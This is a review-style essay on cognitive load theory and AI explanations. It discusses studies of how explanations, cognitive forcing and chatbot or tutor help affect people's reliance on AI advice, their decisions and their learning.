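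The results here leave out the 14% of participants whose answers looked random. When people could see the attributions, the simulation matched all of them to one strategy, adding up the scores. With importance scores, only 37–39% did this. They couldn't see which output the scores supported, so they had to guess each feature's direction from earlier cases. Another 22–35% ignored the explanation and went by the features they thought mattered. A few treated the scores as if they were the applicant's own figures.

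Leaving information out of an explanation can add to cognitive load, as removing a label from a diagram can. Importance scores omit the signs that attributions show, along with the size of any score that counted against the output, so a count of visual elements would rate them as slightly easier. But readers have to supply the direction themselves and hold it in memory along with everything else.

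The researchers also used CoAX to simulate experiments they hadn't run. As the number of features rose from one to nine, simulated readers without an explanation got worse at predicting the model, while those with attributions got better. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test on people. Real readers may tire or stop reading well before they have added up nine scores.

### Applying the theory to explanations

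None of these studies set out to test cognitive load theory. Fox and Rey (2024) make the most direct attempt to apply it, in *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability*. They argue that when an explanation is too demanding, people may give up on it or notice only the parts that match what they already believe. Their main example is algebraic machine learning, a hybrid method that looked promising for explanation, but they conclude that it can impose a high load even when used with a decision tree. They extend the argument to SHAP, LIME and a third method called Contextual Importance and Utility.

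This perspective paper argues from cognitive load theory and doesn't report an experiment. Its claim that designers could use the theory's principles seems right for layout. A SHAP chart with its feature names in a separate key would split the reader's attention, and a sentence that repeats what the bars show could be redundant for someone who reads such charts every day.

The distinction between intrinsic and extraneous load is harder to apply to model explanations than to lessons. In a lesson, intrinsic load comes from whatever the teacher wants students to learn, but people often haven't agreed on what the reader of a model explanation should take away. An auditor checking a bank's lending model needs to understand how the scores add up, but that arithmetic distracts an applicant who only wants to know how to get a loan. The same chart could have a high intrinsic load for the auditor and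 a high extraneous load for the applicant, so classifying its load requires first deciding what the chart is for.

Some research on explanations borrows more loosely from psychology. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that explanations for data in tables should make more use of prototypes, which are typical cases or typical parts of cases. A whole case with 500 columns is too much to take in, so they recommend combinations of a few features. Their example is a home of at least 250 square metres, within two kilometres of the centre and built since 2020, which a reader can think of as a luxury property. They also recommend showing fewer prototypes, because too many would exceed the limit of working memory, which they put at seven plus or minus two items.

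Seven is only a rough figure, and the limit applies to what people have to hold in mind at once. Someone who looks at ten similar cases one after another needn't remember all ten. The point about combinations is better, but it depends on the reader. "Luxury property" is one element for an estate agent. A combination that doesn't correspond to anything the reader knows is three separate conditions with a label, and the 2018 experiments suggest that a label alone slows readers down. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that the right number of prototypes is an open question and call for experiments with people to find a counterpart to Miller's rule for this kind of data.

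None of this work counts element interactivity for particular readers, as Chen and colleagues do for algebra. *Engaging with AI* (2025) calculates an "Explanation Information Load" for six ways of presenting AI advice, ranging from 0.60 for a simple confidence level to 1.97 for questions that the AI asks the user, but a single figure for each format doesn't account for what the user already knows. COGAM checks its count against people's reading times, but it counts the marks on a chart whether or not the reader has to combine them. CoXAM models the links between pieces of information and fits its settings to each person, but those settings describe memory and patience, not knowledge of the subject, such as wine or mushrooms.

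It wouldn't be difficult to test the theory directly. Researchers could give loan officers and members of the public two explanations with the same number of items, a list of weights and a tree in which each question depends on the last. They would count the interacting elements for each group beforehand and make a good and a bad layout of each explanation. The theory predicts that a bad layout would do the most harm to members of the public given the tree, and little to anyone given the weights. CoXAM's comparison of rules and weights comes closest to this test, but its participants were all lay people, and the tree suited one dataset better than the other.

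## Why an easier explanation may not improve a decision

Most studies of model explanations have measured how long people take to read one, how hard they find it, or how well they can predict the model's output from it. A loan officer could do well on all of these measures and still approve bad loans. To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to measure how good the decisions are, especially when the model is wrong.

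### The case for overload

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, which are the best evidence that explanations can overload people. Participants used a model to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and almost always the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model differed. For some people it used two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms), and for others all eight. Some could see the weight the model gave each fact, such as $350,000 for a bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price.

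For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict. Then they saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, which was much too high.

| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Who could predict the model's output? | People who saw two weights did best, and people who saw eight did worst |
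| Who followed the model on ordinary apartments? | People who saw two weights followed it no more closely than people who saw none of the eight |
| Who corrected its large mistake? | People who could not see the weights corrected it more than people who could |

People would have benefited from following the model on ordinary apartments, because its predictions were better than their own. Those who saw two weights said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they didn't act on that confidence. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, produced the same results, except that it found no difference in confidence.

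Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights overwhelmed people, so they missed the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the inflated price if they saw the weights. With the warning, seeing the weights made no significant difference. Overload would also explain why people who saw all eight weights in the first two experiments made the worst price estimates.

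The researchers never measured load, though, and two weights are not much to take in. If the amount of information had caused people to miss the mistake, eight weights should have been clearly worse than two, but the number of weights had no strong effect. The warning helped even though it gave people more to read, probably because it told them where to look. This fits Sweller's early idea that people fail to learn from a puzzle because they attend to the wrong thing. Visible weights may also have made a bad price look justified.

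Overload is a better explanation for the poor results with eight weights on ordinary apartments, although the model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which some people may have taken for an error.

Showing people the model's weights did no harm in the third experiment, in which they estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about an apartment were more likely to notice its strange layout.

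### When less effort means less checking

An explanation that is easy to accept may lead people to think less. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely examine each explanation an AI system gives. Instead, they form a general view of the system's competence, and the mere presence of explanations can make it seem more competent. People would then rely on it too much.

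Their remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

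Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
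| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Rated difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not improve results overall. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the immediate explanation and about 67% with forcing. So the extra thought probably also led them to reject some good advice. Even with forcing, people did much worse than those without AI on the meals the AI got wrong.

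Forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists measure as "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of this group who got the whole replacement right from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

A partial explanation is a milder way to make people think, because it leaves something for the reader to work out. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes designs that show explanatory information but withhold the recommendation at first. In the loan example, the clerk would see income +3, debt −3 and missed payment −2, and would have to add them up and decide. The sum is easy, and doing it makes the clerk look at every score. Van Merriënboer used a similar method when he gave his students partly finished programs.

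But the scores come from the machine's own reasoning, and they don't help the clerk consider anything the machine ignored. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that too much friction can also raise cognitive load and lower both performance and trust.

Overreliance can also be a sensible way to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh what they would gain by checking an answer against the effort it would take. Suppose a clerk can put a price on both, and that a check always catches a mistake:

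| How often the AI is wrong | Cost of missing a mistake | Average gain from checking | Effort of checking | Worth checking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 4 | £20 | £5 | £6 | No |
| 1 in 4 | £20 | £5 | £3, with a clearer explanation | Yes |
| 1 in 4 | £40 | £10 | £6 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | £20 | £0.20 | £3, with a clearer explanation | No |

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments in which people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations didn't reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, where finding the exit alone took much more effort. They reduced it more when they were easier to follow. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

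This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal by listing an estimate for each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the calories yourself. An explanation can also be easy to read but hard to check. A clerk can read "Debt −3" in a second but has to know a lot about loans to judge whether 3 is the right penalty.

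The last row of the table describes Bainbridge's problem with reliable automation. When a system is almost always right, a clearer explanation hardly changes whether checking it is worth the effort. The maze experiments support the idea that effort and rewards matter, but they don't show that people can judge how often a real system fails.

### When the explanation adds nothing

Even someone who reads an explanation carefully may gain nothing from it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) work out, before anyone uses an explanation, the most it could improve a decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is, given the facts of the case. An explanation can't help this person, because the method that produced it used only those facts and the model's prediction. It can help real people only because they don't make full use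 of the information they have.

If 60% of a bank's applicants would repay, a clerk who approves everyone is right 60% of the time. If the best possible use of the application form would make the clerk right 80% of the time, an explanation can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Guo and colleagues call this maximum the explanation's theoretic value, although it depends only on the task and would be the same for any explanation.

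Next, clerks decide without the explanation, and the researchers calculate the best score anyone could get by knowing only the clerks' decisions. If that score is 78%, the clerks already use nearly everything on the form, and only 2 points are left to gain. If it is 65%, 15 points are left to gain. The researchers then give some clerks the explanation and compare the actual improvement with the possible one.

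Guo and colleagues applied this method to two published studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 |
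| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Their unaided judgements achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, leaving plenty of room for help. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, and for that task the explanations contained almost no information that their own judgements lacked.

Random highlighting helped almost as much as the real highlighting, even though it can't have shown anyone how the model reasoned. Perhaps people read the reviews more carefully when some words stood out. If so, a good part of the gain from the real highlighting may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

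Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the failure with sentiment, but they applied it after the results were known. It would be more convincing to calculate the possible gain before running the experiment. Still, their advice to try a task on a few people without explanations takes little effort to follow, and it could save researchers from testing ten chart designs on a task that people already do well.

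The method requires a correct answer that nobody disputes, so it is better suited to detecting fake reviews or predicting loan repayment than to choosing between a good hospital and a cheap one.

The unusual apartment illustrates their argument. Everyone could see on the page that it had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the warning gave an ideal reader no new information. It helped because real readers had overlooked those details.

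Adding detail to an explanation may soon stop adding information. In another demonstration, a reader used a list of one to five of a model's most important internal features to judge whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The possible gain stopped growing after three features, but the reader kept improving up to five. The reader was a language model standing in for a person, so the result doesn't show how much a person could take in.

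### When a simple explanation is wrong

One way to make a model easier to understand is to simplify the model itself, as COGAM does. The chart then shows exactly how the model works. The simpler model may be less accurate, although the apartment model was almost as accurate with two facts as with eight.

The other way is to keep the complicated model and describe it with something simpler. The risk is losing fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that some loss is unavoidable. If a simple stand-in did exactly what the model does, people could use the stand-in to understand the model, and the model would no longer need explaining.

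Suppose the bank's model adds 1 point for every £10,000 of income but stops at £30,000. A short explanation says only "+1 for every £10,000". The applicant owes £12,000 and has missed one payment, as before, and a total below zero means a refusal:

| Income | What the model does | What the short explanation implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £30,000 | 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, refuse | 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, refuse |
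| £50,000 | 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, refuse | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, approve |

The short explanation accurately describes why the bank refused the applicant. But if the applicant finds a job that pays £50,000 and applies again, the bank will refuse again. A curve that flattens at £30,000 would have prevented this by showing that earning more than that doesn't help, though the applicant would have had a little more to hold in mind.

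The usual measures of load would not reveal the problem. People would probably read the short version faster and rate it easier, and they could use it to predict the bank's decision for most applicants. The error matters only when someone uses the short version to answer a question about higher incomes.

Afroogh and colleagues go further and say that the fidelity of such an explanation is either imperfect or unknown. They would rather have experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes than try to explain it. That seems too pessimistic about simple explanations. A designer can run the explanation and the model on thousands of cases, see where they disagree, and add a condition such as "up to £30,000". Each condition adds to what people have to read, so the designer has to decide which errors would mislead them. The income limit matters more to an applicant deciding what to change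 than to one who only wants to know why they were refused.

### What a rating of effort leaves out

People in Buçinca's experiment found the task easier with an AI than without one, and equally difficult whether they saw the AI's explanation immediately or had to wait or think first. But when the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, they accepted it 64% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately, and 48% of the time if they had to wait or think first.

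The fall in rated difficulty from 3.66 to about 2.85 could mean that the explanation helped people find the right ingredient, or that they let the AI find it. In cognitive load theory's terms, the explanation might have removed extraneous load, such as searching for facts, or the thinking that the decision required. A single difficulty rating would fall in both cases, and load scales used in lessons have the same problem.

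The averages may also hide opposite reactions. People who enjoy hard thinking rated the task slightly harder with forcing (2.70 versus 2.50), while the others rated it slightly easier (2.96 versus 3.27). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Herm's X-ray results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The explanations that lowered effort and raised accuracy may have taught the students what to look for, but they may also have made them more willing to accept the model's answers, which were usually correct. Researchers can tell these effects apart by including cases where the model is wrong and reporting accuracy on those cases separately. If people find the task easy and still catch the model's mistakes, the effort they saved was probably unnecessary.

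### When better presentation does help

Clear explanations still matter despite these limits, because a bad layout can make useful information too much trouble to check. Suppose a clerk sees "missed payment −2" and the evidence is somewhere in a 40-page file. Most clerks will accept the score without checking. If the relevant line of the bank statement appears next to the score, the clerk can see in a few seconds whether the payment was really late.

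This is Sweller's remedy for split attention. It should improve decisions by making checking easier, which is the reason Vasconcelos and colleagues give, but it wouldn't help a clerk judge whether 2 points is a fair penalty.

Experimental results are mixed, as one would expect if the effect depends heavily on the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. They found that explanations or other changes helped in seven studies, did harm in five, and had no clear effect in six. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, who may not have known enough to check even a clearly presented answer.

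### A theory of too much transparency

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, try to predict mathematically when explanations become harmful. In their theory, explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and drains their autonomy, or sense of control over a decision. When autonomy falls too low, the person gives up on the system. People with more working memory can lose more autonomy before this happens.

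Autonomy grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the amount of information, I, which runs from 0 to 5:

rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

At I = 1 the rate is 0.04, so autonomy grows. At I = 4 it is −0.26, and autonomy shrinks quickly. The turning point is about I = 1.5. Margondai and Mouloua add random fluctuations, then calculate when a system should show more information and when it should stop. In their simulation, 96% of users gave up when the system always showed as much information as possible, compared with 47% under the best policy.

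They have not yet reported a test on people, although they say an experiment is under way. They simulated users who obey their equations and checked that the averages matched the formulas they had derived from the same equations, which they call validation. This shows that they did most of the mathematics correctly, but not that real people behave this way.

Margondai and Mouloua assume their main result, that decisions are best with a moderate amount of information. They calculate the quality of a decision as 10 × I × exp(−0.04 × I²), which rises and then falls as I increases, whatever people do. This formula peaks at about I = 3.5, but the paper reports a peak at 2. They also credit Buçinca and colleagues with finding that too much explanation makes decisions worse, but that experiment mostly varied when people saw an explanation and hardly varied how much it contained.

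The theory also does not distinguish useful information from irrelevant information. A paragraph of irrelevant statistics and a one-line warning about the bathrooms would drain the battery equally if they had the same value of I, even though the warning clearly helped people. The theory's most useful prediction is that people with less working memory will give up on detailed explanations sooner. Researchers could test this by measuring each participant's working memory beforehand, as Seufert did with students.

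### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

In the most recent overall estimate, from October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

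Vaccaro and colleagues report that people working with an AI gained more over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They report no link between explanations and whether a person and an AI together did better than the better of the two alone, though they do report one between dividing up the work and that outcome.

An explanation could therefore help mainly by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. In this analysis, people also gained more when the AI outperformed them. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because they didn't correct for multiple testing, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The analysis also leaves out simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about weights and curves.

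The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 74 studies covered mostly those older systems. The combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and explanations made no significant difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed those 74 studies and found that the effect of explanations may depend on whether people are also told the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the studies gave this feedback in any condition. When people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 better, although the margin of error includes zero.

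People who find out when the AI was wrong can learn which of its explanations to distrust, rather than having only the explanation to go by. But the result with feedback rests on 24 comparisons, and none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies that gave feedback may have used tasks in which people had more to contribute, which could explain the result.

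## What people learn from AI explanations and answers

Someone who regularly gets an AI's advice and then hears the right answer may learn enough about loans or apartments to decide well without the AI. Cognitive load researchers judge a lesson by whether people know more afterwards, and AI advice can be judged the same way.

An AI's answer can remove the search that overloads a beginner, as a worked example does. Suppose a student is stuck on (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 and asks a chatbot for help:

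| Help | What the student sees | What is left to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | 5/16 | Copy it |
| Full solution | 7/8 − 4/8 = 3/8, then 3/8 × 5/6 = 15/48 = 5/16 | Study the steps |
| Hint | "Turn 1/2 into eighths first" | Subtract, multiply and simplify |

When a student asks an AI for help with a homework problem, an answer alone takes the least effort to read but doesn't show the method. A full solution is a worked example, but the student learns from it only by studying it. In Sweller and Cooper's algebra experiments, students had to solve a similar problem after each example, so they had a reason to read it carefully. A student who only wants to finish the homework doesn't have that reason, because they need only the final answer.

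Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, use cognitive load theory to judge when it helps students. They argue that students benefit when an AI takes over extraneous load, such as checking grammar, because this leaves more capacity for the subject. Students lose out when the AI takes over the intrinsic work, for example by writing the whole essay.

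This rule is sensible, but how it applies to a task depends on what the student is trying to learn. Grammar distracts a student writing about the causes of a war, but it is part of the lesson for someone learning English. Lodge and Loble also rely on "desirable difficulties", the idea that lasting learning takes some effort. This fits awkwardly with Sweller's view that searching for a solution wastes a beginner's effort. If Sweller is right, a beginner loses nothing when an AI removes the search, provided that they then study the solution.

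### Advice with and without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what people learn by accident while an AI helps them decide. Participants judged which of two meals had more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested what they had learned. Within each experiment, each participant got every kind of help, each kind for different facts.

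The scores measure how much of the possible improvement people made. Someone who goes from 50% to 60% correct has closed a fifth of the gap to 100%, which counts as 0.20.

| Experiment | Help with the second question | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards, without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (251 people) | The AI's answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 1 | Only "correct" or "not quite" after answering | 0.17 | 0.19 |
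| 2 (268 people) | Own choice first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Only "correct" or "not quite" after answering | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 3 (221 people) | The AI's explanation, but no answer | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Only "correct" or "not quite" after answering | 0.16 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of AI help led to better decisions, but only the kind that left out the answer taught people more than "correct" or "not quite" alone. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with 270 new participants and found the same pattern. They think that people who saw only the explanation had to use it to make a choice, while people who saw the answer could ignore the explanation.

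Cognitive load doesn't seem to explain this. A single sentence about avocados has almost no element interactivity and wouldn't overload anyone, so under the theory its presentation should hardly matter. But the presentation mattered a great deal, probably because it determined whether people thought about the sentence at all.

The second experiment had the most surprising result. Making people choose before seeing the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which had reduced overreliance in earlier work, but here it didn't help people learn. The same people learned much more about other facts (0.35) when they chose first, then found out whether they were right and read the same kind of explanation. One difference is that people couldn't be certain from the AI's advice whether they had made a mistake, because the researchers had told them that the AI was right most of the time but not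 always.

Gajos and Mamykina point out that the screen layout may also have contributed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment but to the answer in the first two. The AI was always right, and the test came within minutes, so the experiments don't show what people would learn from an AI that makes mistakes or what they would remember a week later.

### Explaining a likely mistake

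An explanation may teach more if it addresses the mistake the person was about to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed every reason pilates suits Natalie, including its intensity, its benefits and its indoor group setting. A contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates is better for flexibility.

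To predict the likely mistake, the researchers trained one model on an exercise scientist's choices and another on the choices of ordinary people. They compared the two models' preferred exercises and had a language model describe the differences. Participants made five decisions without help, then 14 with one kind of help, then five more without help. The AI was right in 10 of the 14 cases.

| Help | Right afterwards, without help | Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong |
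| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 39% | 58% |
| AI's choice compared with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| AI's choice compared with the person's own, after they chose | 43% | 59% |
| AI's choice compared with the predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned significantly more than people who got ordinary reasons, and did about as well while they had the AI (56% right, compared with 58%). But they didn't learn significantly more than people who saw a random alternative (p = 0.09), so much of the benefit may come from seeing any comparison.

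Lower cognitive load could explain the gain, but participants' ratings don't support that explanation. To learn from the ordinary explanation why pilates is better than resistance training, a reader has to work out which of the listed reasons don't also apply to resistance training. The contrastive explanation leaves out the features that both exercises share, so the reader doesn't have to do this. Yet the groups rated the task as equally demanding, and among people who had the AI's help, how demanding they found it was unrelated to how much they learned. How competent people felt was also unrelated to how much they learned.

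The gain in skill didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI help got 14% of the answers right, the same as picking one of the seven exercises at random. People without AI got 29% right on the same questions. So people can learn from explanations to make better decisions alone and still accept bad advice.

### Practising with a chatbot

Chatbots differ from these decision aids because the user chooses what kind of help to ask for. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the solution, so they could just type "answer?". After 12 problems the chatbot was removed without warning, and everyone tried three more alone. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who never had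 it.

That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but the chatbot's help made it easy to solve that many. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without the chatbot and 6 of the 191 people with it, so more of the people who were weakest at the problems stayed in the chatbot group. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant.

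Afterwards they asked the chatbot group how they had used it:

| Group in the second experiment | People | Solved alone at the end | Change since the first test (points) | Skipped at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 | 5% |
| Had the chatbot but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | +11 | 7% |
| Never had the chatbot | 277 | 77% | +1 | 7% |

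People chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. Those who ignored the chatbot did better than those who never had it. The chatbot can't have caused that, so the groups must differ in other ways, such as how much they cared about doing well, even though their scores on the first test were similar.

The 6-point gap is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two main groups. It also roughly matches what cognitive load theory predicts for people who already know the basics. Everyone in the analysis had solved at least one simple fraction problem, and people who know a procedure learn more by using it than by seeing solutions. People without the chatbot also made more mistakes while practising, and the screen showed them the correct solution after each mistake.

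Liu and colleagues' preferred explanation is that people who are used to instant answers give up sooner. In the first experiment, the chatbot group skipped more of the final problems (20% against 11%). In the second, the difference was smaller (10% against 7%) and not significant. Participants may also have skipped problems for other reasons, since their pay did not depend on how many they solved and losing a helpful tool may have annoyed them.

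### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with 52 people who could already program. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

People with the AI assistant found the tasks easier but didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had met more errors and had to fix them. People without AI also thought they had learned more, so in this case participants had some idea that the assistant reduced learning.

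The researchers watched recordings of the screens and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
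| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The last group used the AI's code as a worked example. They had almost the same help as the people who let it write everything, but they then studied the result. Their score fits Sweller's theory, though it comes from only two people, who chose to work that way. The group that took longest scored worst, so time and effort don't guarantee learning. That group may have included weaker programmers who had to ask for more fixes.

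A trial run of the experiment does not fit easily with the idea that offloading extraneous load helps people learn. People without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, an extraneous load that the AI removed. If limited capacity had been the problem, the people with AI should have learned more about Trio. They finished faster but scored 1.7 standard deviations lower on the quiz. The researchers then gave everyone syntax hints for the main experiment, and the gap fell to 0.74 standard deviations. The trial run had only 20 people, so the size of the fall means little, but the AI group learned less both times.

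### Tutors in schools

Most AI tutors for schools try to avoid these problems by not giving the answer. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes, half of which used Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot. About three-quarters of its messages contained questions that led pupils towards the solution, and 2% gave the solution directly. Over eight weeks, the classes with Gemini improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval for this difference is 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

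Google also reports a gain of 0.38 for pupils who used the tutor for the full 12 hours the researchers had asked for. But that calculation attributes the whole benefit to the 69% who reached 12 hours, as if the others had gained nothing. At Google's own estimate of 0.016 per hour, 12 hours would produce a gain of about 0.19.

In Tennessee, an AI tutor that also coached students without giving answers added very little. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, where some students used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other research has found for Khan Academy without AI. The students rarely used Khanmigo, and when they did, they seldom discussed mathematics with it.

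Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tool as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report mentions another study of an AI tutoring program, in which students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

The way schools used the tutors explains the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee better than cognitive load does. Cognitive load is an unlikely explanation because a tutor can't overload a student who never opens it. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each lesson, set questions for pairs of pupils to work on with Gemini, and led a discussion afterwards. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average. In Tennessee, the tutor was an optional addition to the exercises.

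The gain in Sierra Leone may not have come from Gemini itself. The classes that used it also had tablets, work in pairs and a new lesson structure, any of which could have helped, while the other classes had normal lessons. Sweller and his colleagues raised the same objection to evaluations of inquiry teaching. Google did give teachers in both groups the same training and hired another organisation to write the tests, which rules out some simpler explanations.

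University students seem more willing to use a tutor well. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students a textbook to prepare for an exam and paid them for good results. Some could also use an AI tutor, either freely or only after reading on their own. The tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading, perhaps because they had money at stake and would have to take the exam alone.

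### What load can explain

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of cognitive load when learning from an AI and from a human teacher. It pooled four studies with 268 surgical trainees who practised on simulators. The AI tutors were systems that tracked how a trainee handled the instruments and gave automatic feedback, not chatbots. The comparison groups learned from an expert.

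Trainees with AI reported more extraneous load than those without it, by 0.23 points on a questionnaire, but experts rated their skills 0.20 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their computer-scored performance did not differ significantly. This evidence is too weak to count for or against the theory. The group with more extraneous load should have done worse if that load were the main influence on learning, but the differences in load and rated skill are tiny, and the difference in skill was mainly due to one study with a high risk of bias.

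The theory is more useful for deciding whether a tutor should withhold the answer. Sweller advises showing beginners the full solution first, and a tutor that only asks leading questions makes them search for it. Designers treat withholding answers as the safe choice because people who ask for them often learn little, but the results from Sierra Leone fit the worry that it hinders beginners. According to the trial's estimate of how the effect varied, pupils who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while those who began one below gained only about 0.06. Google suspects that weaker pupils lacked motivation, reading skills or experience with computers, which is just as plausible.

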